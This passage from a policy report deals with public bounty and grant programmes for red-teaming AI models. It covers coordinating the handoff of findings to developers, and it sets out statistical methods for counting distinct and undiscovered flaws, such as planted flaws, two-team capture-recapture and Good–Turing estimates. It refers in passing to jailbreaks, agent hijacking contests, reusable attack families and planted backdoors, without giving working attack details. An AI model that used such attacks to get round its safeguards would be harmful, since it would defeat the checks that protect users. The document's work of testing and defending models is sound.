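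Some of the same people also criticise the programme. Reports enter through a system run by the CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University, and Moussouris said the center had too few analysts for a programme of this size. Without more money, reports could wait for weeks or months. She also warned that a single store of unfixed flaws would be "a juicy target" for hackers. *Gold Eagle*, a post by her company, Luta Security, argues that the government and most private organisations still lack the basic processes for handling vulnerabilities.

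Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI coding security firm Corridor, said the government did not need to step in and that Congress had already given the job of raising awareness to the cybersecurity agency CISA. GovCIO's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* says Gold Eagle's success depends on whether companies trust it enough to share what they find. Moussouris doubts that they will trust the Treasury, which has no history in this work. Companies also have other options, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a September alert from the law firm Wiley, describes state and private schemes alongside the federal one. Lorenc's firm, Chainguard, runs one of the private schemes, so it has a stake in how the schemes divide the work.

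The shortage of analysts is the most serious of these objections, because a clearinghouse that cannot keep up delays every report it receives. Stamos's point about duplication is weaker for AI models than for software, since models have no institution as well established as CISA or the CERT Coordination Center. The CERT Coordination Center accepts reports about AI, so it might handle a hijacked agent. But the executive order concerns "software vulnerabilities", and a jailbreak that produces weapons instructions has no obvious place in a system built to distribute patches. A sponsor of research on AI models should not count on Gold Eagle to get its findings to the people who can fix them.

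### A handoff plan to settle before launch

The sponsor has the most influence over developers before the programme opens, while it is still choosing which models to include. The terms below are a starting point, and the time periods in them are judgement calls.

| Item | What to agree in advance |
|---|---|
| Named recipient | One person and a deputy at each developer, with the authority to order a change, and a contact at each firm that sells a product under test |
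| Deadline | A reply within three working days, then a fix or a written refusal within 90 days, or within seven days if someone is already using the attack |
| Retest | At least 300 attempts, plus reworded attacks and innocent requests, once after the fix and again on the next version of the model |
| Publication date | A summary of each finding 120 days after the developer receives it, and a full report six months after the programme closes |
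| Reserved budget | Money for coordination, retests and support, which the sponsor cannot spend on rewards |

If a company won't name a recipient, the sponsor can leave its model out, unless the model is so widely used that the public needs the results anyway. For a tool, the recipient should be an organisation that has agreed to run it. DARPA and the AIxCC teams had to look for such organisations afterwards, and most infrastructure operators weren't ready.

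The publication date should hold even if the sponsor changes its mind. The sponsor's agreement with the testers could let them publish their own account, without dangerous details, if the official report is more than 30 days late. An agency might be reluctant to sign this, but such a clause would have given the testers in the 2024 exercise a clear right to publish what they found. The independent reviewer could grant one extension of up to 60 days if a fix is nearly ready.

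Coordinating handoffs to developers and retesting the flaws costs little compared with finding them. If each of the 60 bounty findings in the £5 million programme from the section on grants affects two developers, there will be 120 handoffs. At ten hours of staff time each and £60 an hour, coordinating them costs £72,000. Two retests per handoff, each taking three hours of staff time and about £12 of model use, cost another £46,000.

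That programme set aside £200,000 for retests, so more than £150,000 would remain for difficult cases and for testing detectors on new models. It also had £500,000 to help people use the results. After coordination costs, this would pay two engineers for nearly two years to install and maintain the best tools for the organisations that had agreed to run them. The sponsor could instead offer part of the £500,000 as a follow-up prize, as DARPA did, and pay half when a team reports a real flaw and half when the fix passes its retest.

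## Measuring whether the money found anything new

A sponsor can pay for thousands of successful attacks and learn nothing the developer didn't already know. To judge a programme, the sponsor has to count distinct findings, estimate how many flaws the entrants missed, and work out what would have happened without the money. Estimates of missed flaws are rough and can be wrong without any sign of it. The comparison with what would have happened without the money matters most, but few sponsors have made it.

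### Why the usual counts mislead

The number of attempts mostly reflects how many people took part and how long they stayed. The number of successes isn't a much better measure of novelty. In the 2025 hijacking contest, successes kept pace with attempts. Dziemian and colleagues removed only exact duplicates of an attack on the same model and scenario, so changing a comma was enough to make an attack count as new. In the agent contest earlier that year, *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found groups of nearly identical attacks that each worked in at least five scenarios and on at least two models.

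Awarding a prize is also weak evidence that the money found anything new. Williams looked at a list of about 200 innovation prizes and found that sponsors had awarded all but a handful, but a sponsor may have picked a goal that several firms were about to reach anyway.

### Five better measures

The first measure is the number of distinct confirmed findings, counting all reports that a single fix would stop as one finding. The others are the share of these findings that were new to the developer, the share the developer fixed, the share that still work on its next model, and the full cost of each finding.

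Full cost is often much higher than the reward. The £5 million programme from the section on grants set aside £900,000 for about 60 bounty findings, or £15,000 each. Reviews, expert checks, handoffs and retests add about £370,000. If the sponsor's own staff cost another £230,000, the total is £1.5 million. Suppose the programme receives 250 confirmed successes, which reduce to 60 distinct findings:

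| What the sponsor counts | Number | Full cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed successful attacks | 250 | £6,000 |
| Distinct findings | 60 | £25,000 |
| Distinct findings new to the developer | 36 | About £41,700 |
| New findings that the developer fixed | 24 | £62,500 |

The third row depends on the developer's honesty, since a company may prefer to say it already knew about a flaw. Before testing starts, the sponsor can ask the developer to give an independent person a dated, sealed list of known weaknesses, and then count anything missing from the list as new.

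If 15 of the 60 findings still work on the next model, the other 45 may have stopped working because of the programme or because the developer's general training improved. Withholding some attacks from the developer, as suggested for the hijacking contest, helps to distinguish between these causes.

All these measures count a trivial flaw the same as a disastrous one. *Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) points out that ten defects behind an obscure menu threaten fewer users than one on the sign-in screen. The sponsor should therefore report each measure separately by severity level.

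### Planting flaws to see how many people find

Suppose organisers plant 20 flaws in a test copy of an agent. Entrants find 16 of them, or 80%, along with 48 real flaws. If they also found 80% of the real flaws, there were 48 / 0.8 = 60 real flaws, and they missed 12. Twenty is a small sample, so the true detection rate could plausibly be from 58% to 92%, which puts the number of real flaws between about 52 and 82.

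The calculation assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. AIxCC's finalists found 86% of the planted flaws and 25 real ones, which would imply 29 real flaws in total. It is hard to believe that only four remain, because the 24 code bases that Zhang and colleagues list contain more than nine million lines. Difficulty also varied among the planted backdoors in TrojAI, where detectors did perfectly on reliable backdoors and much worse on unreliable ones.

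In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), the language model Qwen2.5-72B found the flaw in 91% of C files that had one, but only 39% of the flaws in files that had nine. Newer models probably do better, but organisers should still avoid crowding planted flaws together.

Testing with real flaws avoids the bias of artificial ones but favours the kinds of flaw that people already find. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 40 code changes that had introduced real vulnerabilities. The organisation had learned of these through bounties, penetration tests and its own engineers, so the test provides little evidence about whether AI reviewers can find the kinds of flaw that all three tend to miss.

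A more modest use of planted flaws is to compare one search with another. *Mutation Analysis* (2022) recommends making many tiny changes to a program and counting those that testing fails to catch. It calls this count an ordinal measure of the remaining defects, which means the count can rank programs but can't show how many defects each one has. A sponsor that plants similar flaws every year could likewise learn whether this year's entrants searched better than last year's.

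### Comparing two independent teams

The second method comes from estimating the size of animal populations. Biologists tag some animals, release them, and later check what share of a second catch has tags, as *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains. Software engineers have used the same idea since the early 1990s, treating the defects each inspector finds as a catch.

Suppose one team finds 40 flaws in a model, another finds 30, and 12 are the same. The second team found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30%. If it found 30% of all the flaws, its 30 findings imply a total of 100:

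40 × 30 / 12 = 100

The teams have found 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 weaknesses between them, so about 42 of the estimated 100 remain. A standard correction for small samples, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) sets out, gives a total of 41 × 31 / 13 − 1, or about 97. The 95% interval is roughly 65 to 129, so the uncertainty is much larger than the correction.

That interval allows only for chance. The method also assumes that when one team finds a flaw, the other is no more or less likely to find it. Two teams that start from the same published jailbreaks will tend to find the same easy flaws. If this raises the overlap from 12 to 20, the estimate falls to 40 × 30 / 20 = 60. The teams now know of 50 flaws and conclude that only ten remain, although the model hasn't changed. A flaw that neither team's methods could reach doesn't affect the estimate.

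Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly shared causes can distort such an estimate. The study used incomplete logs to estimate how many actions an AI agent took in runs where the true number was known. When the estimate used only two logs that had lost records in the same outages, the 95% interval contained the true count in only 10 of 277 runs. These estimates were too low by 54 actions on average, in runs of 316 to 353 actions, yet the typical interval was less than four actions wide, and nothing in the estimates themselves showed that they were wrong. After the study added a different kind of record, the state of the system at the end of the run, the interval contained the true count in 269 of the 277 runs.

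A sponsor should therefore choose teams that work differently, such as one of human testers and one that runs automated attacks. Both teams need to test the same version of the model within the same scope, because dividing up the work also distorts the estimate. If one team concentrates on biology and the other on cyberattacks, they might share only four findings, and the estimate would rise to 300. Mistakes in matching reports distort it too, because counting one flaw as two raises the estimate and merging two different flaws lowers it.

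*Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a cheaper variant in which code reviewers don't fix the flaws they find, then count how many the testing team also finds. It notes that the estimate becomes less useful if developers keep changing the code. Similarly, an estimate for one version of an AI model may not apply to the next.

There may be no fixed total to estimate. *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems* (Spring, 2023) argues that undiscovered vulnerabilities are in practice unlimited, and that organisations should put more effort into fast patching and resilient systems. Jailbreaks fit this argument well because people can reword a request endlessly. The two-team estimate is safer as a guide to what similar teams could still find than as a count of all of a model's weaknesses.

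### Counting the kinds seen only once

The Good–Turing estimate avoids the total and gives the chance that the next success will be of a new kind:

chance of a new kind ≈ kinds seen exactly once / all confirmed successes

Kinds of weakness that have turned up only once are the best clue to those that haven't turned up yet. If 15 kinds appear exactly once among 250 confirmed successes, the estimated chance that the next success reveals a new kind is 15 / 250, or 6%. A sponsor could expect to need about 17 more successes to find the next new kind.

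*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) estimates how likely further fuzzing is to find something new. After 12 hours of testing an image library, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and had seen 447 paths through the code only once. The chance that the next input would reveal a new path was about seven in a million, or one new path every minute and a half. After 24 hours, the chance had fallen to about eight in ten million, and the expected wait was 15 minutes. A tester could reasonably have stopped there. Six more days of fuzzing raised the estimated share of paths found by only about two percentage points.

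A fuzzer can produce millions of samples, but a bounty may produce only a few hundred. Böhme cites a proof that the estimate's mean squared error is below 1/n, where n is the number of samples. With 250 successes, the typical error could therefore be as large as six points, the same size as the estimate. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) includes a guarantee that holds for any mix of common and rare kinds. At 95% confidence, its margin is about 32 points for 250 successes and would be about 5.5 points for the hijacking contest's 8,648.

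Both results assume independent samples, but people copy each other. If entrants reuse every clever attack they hear about, few kinds will appear only once and the estimate will be too low. The method also assumes that the chance of finding each kind stays the same, but entrants learn and move to whatever pays best. Paying only the first person to report a flaw can make the estimate too high, because nobody else has a reason to report it. The sponsor should record repeat reports even if it doesn't pay for them, because if it keeps only one entry per flaw, every flaw appears once and the estimate is always 100%.

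The answer can depend on how the sponsor defines a "kind". *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) applied the estimate to features of text sorted into finer or broader groups. With the finest groups, nearly every item was its own kind and the estimate stayed near 100%. A sponsor that counted each wording of a jailbreak as a kind would never seem to be finished, while one that sorted all 250 successes into four broad families might conclude that nothing was left to find. A reasonable middle course is to count all attacks that one fix would stop as a single kind, provided the sponsor chooses this definition before seeing the results.

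*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) proposes testing estimates in fuzzing by changing the unit of sampling. A sponsor could test this estimate the same way, by counting each entrant's successes of the same kind only once. If the estimate rose from 6% to 25%, a few entrants repeating themselves had probably made the search look more complete than it was.

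Even a good estimate applies to the people searching, not to the public. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas show that the same formula can bound the chance that a user meets an unknown defect, but only if the reports come from ordinary users. They call the result a conservative upper bound, but it is one only on average. In their simulation with 20 equally common bugs and 50 reports, the estimate matched or exceeded the true risk in only 57% of trials.

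### What would have happened anyway

A programme may find 60 flaws that the developer's own staff would have found the same month. Williams separates three questions about any prize: whether the result would have appeared without it, whether the prize sped it up, and whether the prize improved it. Getting a result sooner can be enough to justify a prize. Williams cites an estimate that a promise to buy malaria vaccine would be good value even if it sped up development by only one year and use in poor countries by two. Finding a jailbreak six months early is worth a lot if the model stays in use for years, but very little if the developer replaces it next month.

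The simplest test is to compare the programme's findings with a baseline. Before the programme launches, the sponsor's staff attack the same frozen copy of the target with the best available automated tools. They can report serious flaws to the developer at once, because the frozen copy will still contain them even if the developer fixes them elsewhere. Suppose the programme finds 36 flaws that were new to the developer, and the staff had already found eight of them for £100,000. The programme added the other 28, at about £53,600 each.

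The baseline's average of £12,500 per flaw understates the cost of finding more, though it is far lower. If the first £50,000 of work found seven flaws and the second £50,000 found one, more of the same work would cost at least £50,000 per flaw. A sponsor can extrapolate a little way from such results, but Böhme cites advice not to go beyond double the original effort. Even within that limit, the estimate can be wrong. Ten minutes into one fuzzing run, the formula predicted that the fuzzer would cover 71.7% of the code by the fifteenth minute, but it covered 83.3%.

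Random assignment can help show what the developer or independent researchers would have found later without the bounty, which a baseline can't. A sponsor with 20 similar AI agents to protect could open a bounty on ten chosen at random and leave the others to their usual testing. Six months later, one team that doesn't know which agents were in the bounty would attack all 20. If the agents in the bounty had fewer weaknesses left, the bounty probably caused the difference.

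The sponsor could also randomise rewards. Williams describes an experiment in which more than 500 programmers worked for ten days on a NASA problem. Offering some groups a $1,000 prize nearly doubled their performance, and the most skilled programmers responded most. In a bounty, the effect is harder to measure because entrants may leave other targets for the better-paid ones. Suppose 20 targets would normally produce six findings each. The sponsor doubles the reward on ten, which then produce eight each while the others fall to four. Comparing the two groups would suggest that the higher reward doubled the number of findings, but the total is still 120. The sponsor could reduce this problem by raising rewards on all targets in randomly chosen months, without announcing the months in advance.

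Twenty targets are also too few to detect a small effect. If the number of findings typically varies by three from one target to the next, a comparison with ten targets in each group would reliably detect only a difference of about four findings. The sponsor could pool results over several years or agree on a common design with other governments.

For grants, the natural comparison is between applicants who narrowly won funding and those who narrowly missed it, as Howell and colleagues did with Air Force awards. The sponsor has to keep every applicant's score and ask permission at the start to follow up with those it rejects. Two years later, it can compare how many confirmed findings or usable tools each group produced. Some rejected teams will have found money elsewhere, which is useful evidence that the public grant wasn't essential. The comparison doesn't show how much the grant helped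 the best applicants, because they scored well above the cutoff.

A programme with eight grants has very few near misses. It could fund the five strongest proposals and choose the other three by lottery from the next nine. Comparing three winners with six losers would show little after one round, but five rounds would give 15 winners and 30 losers. Applicants may dislike a lottery, but reviewers can rarely rank proposals of similar quality with much confidence.

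### An evaluation plan to fix before launch

A sponsor should publish its test plan before seeing the results, including how it will handle missing ones, because a sponsor that chooses its test afterwards can nearly always find one that its programme passes. Theodoro's study registered its criterion in advance and met it on the 277 runs that passed quality checks. Counting the 23 excluded runs as failures made the result inconclusive. A bounty has the same problem when a developer never replies, and the plan below counts the flaws in its model as unfixed.

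The plan is for the £1.5 million bounty. Its thresholds are judgement calls that each sponsor should adapt to its own costs.

| Item | What the sponsor fixes in advance |
|---|---|
| Added finding | A confirmed flaw, distinct from the others, that is missing from the developer's sealed list and that the baseline did not find |
| Baseline | £100,000 of staff time and automated attacks on the same frozen target |
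| Planted flaws | Twenty, of varied difficulty, known only to two organisers |
| Full cost | Rewards, reviews, staff, handoffs and retests |
| Fixed | The flaw fails its retest within 90 days of the developer receiving it; no reply counts as not fixed |
| Evaluator | An outside body with no stake in renewal, which reports 12 months after launch |

The evaluator's results then lead to one of four decisions:

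| Added findings | Other evidence | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| At least 25, at £60,000 or less each | The developer fixed at least half | Renew for a year |
| At least 25, at £60,000 or less each | The developer fixed fewer than half | Redesign: move money from rewards to handoffs, and replace developers that do not respond |
| Fewer, or more expensive | Entrants found fewer than half of the planted flaws | Redesign: raise the top rewards or give better access, because the search was weak |
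| Fewer, or more expensive | Entrants found at least half of the planted flaws | Close, publish the results and spend the money on another target |

The planted flaws help distinguish a target with little left to find from one that nobody searched properly. The two-team and Good–Turing estimates aren't in the decision rule because their margins of error are too wide, but they can help the sponsor choose the next target.

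The example programme produced 28 added findings at about £53,600 each. If the developer fixed 18 of them, the sponsor would renew. If four more of the 28 had been on the developer's sealed list, the programme would have been one short of the 25 required, and the choice between redesign and closure would have depended on the planted flaws. Any fixed threshold will sometimes separate two programmes that are almost equally good. The sponsor can reduce this problem by setting a margin in advance, such as three findings either side of 25, within which the evaluator may recommend a six-month extension.
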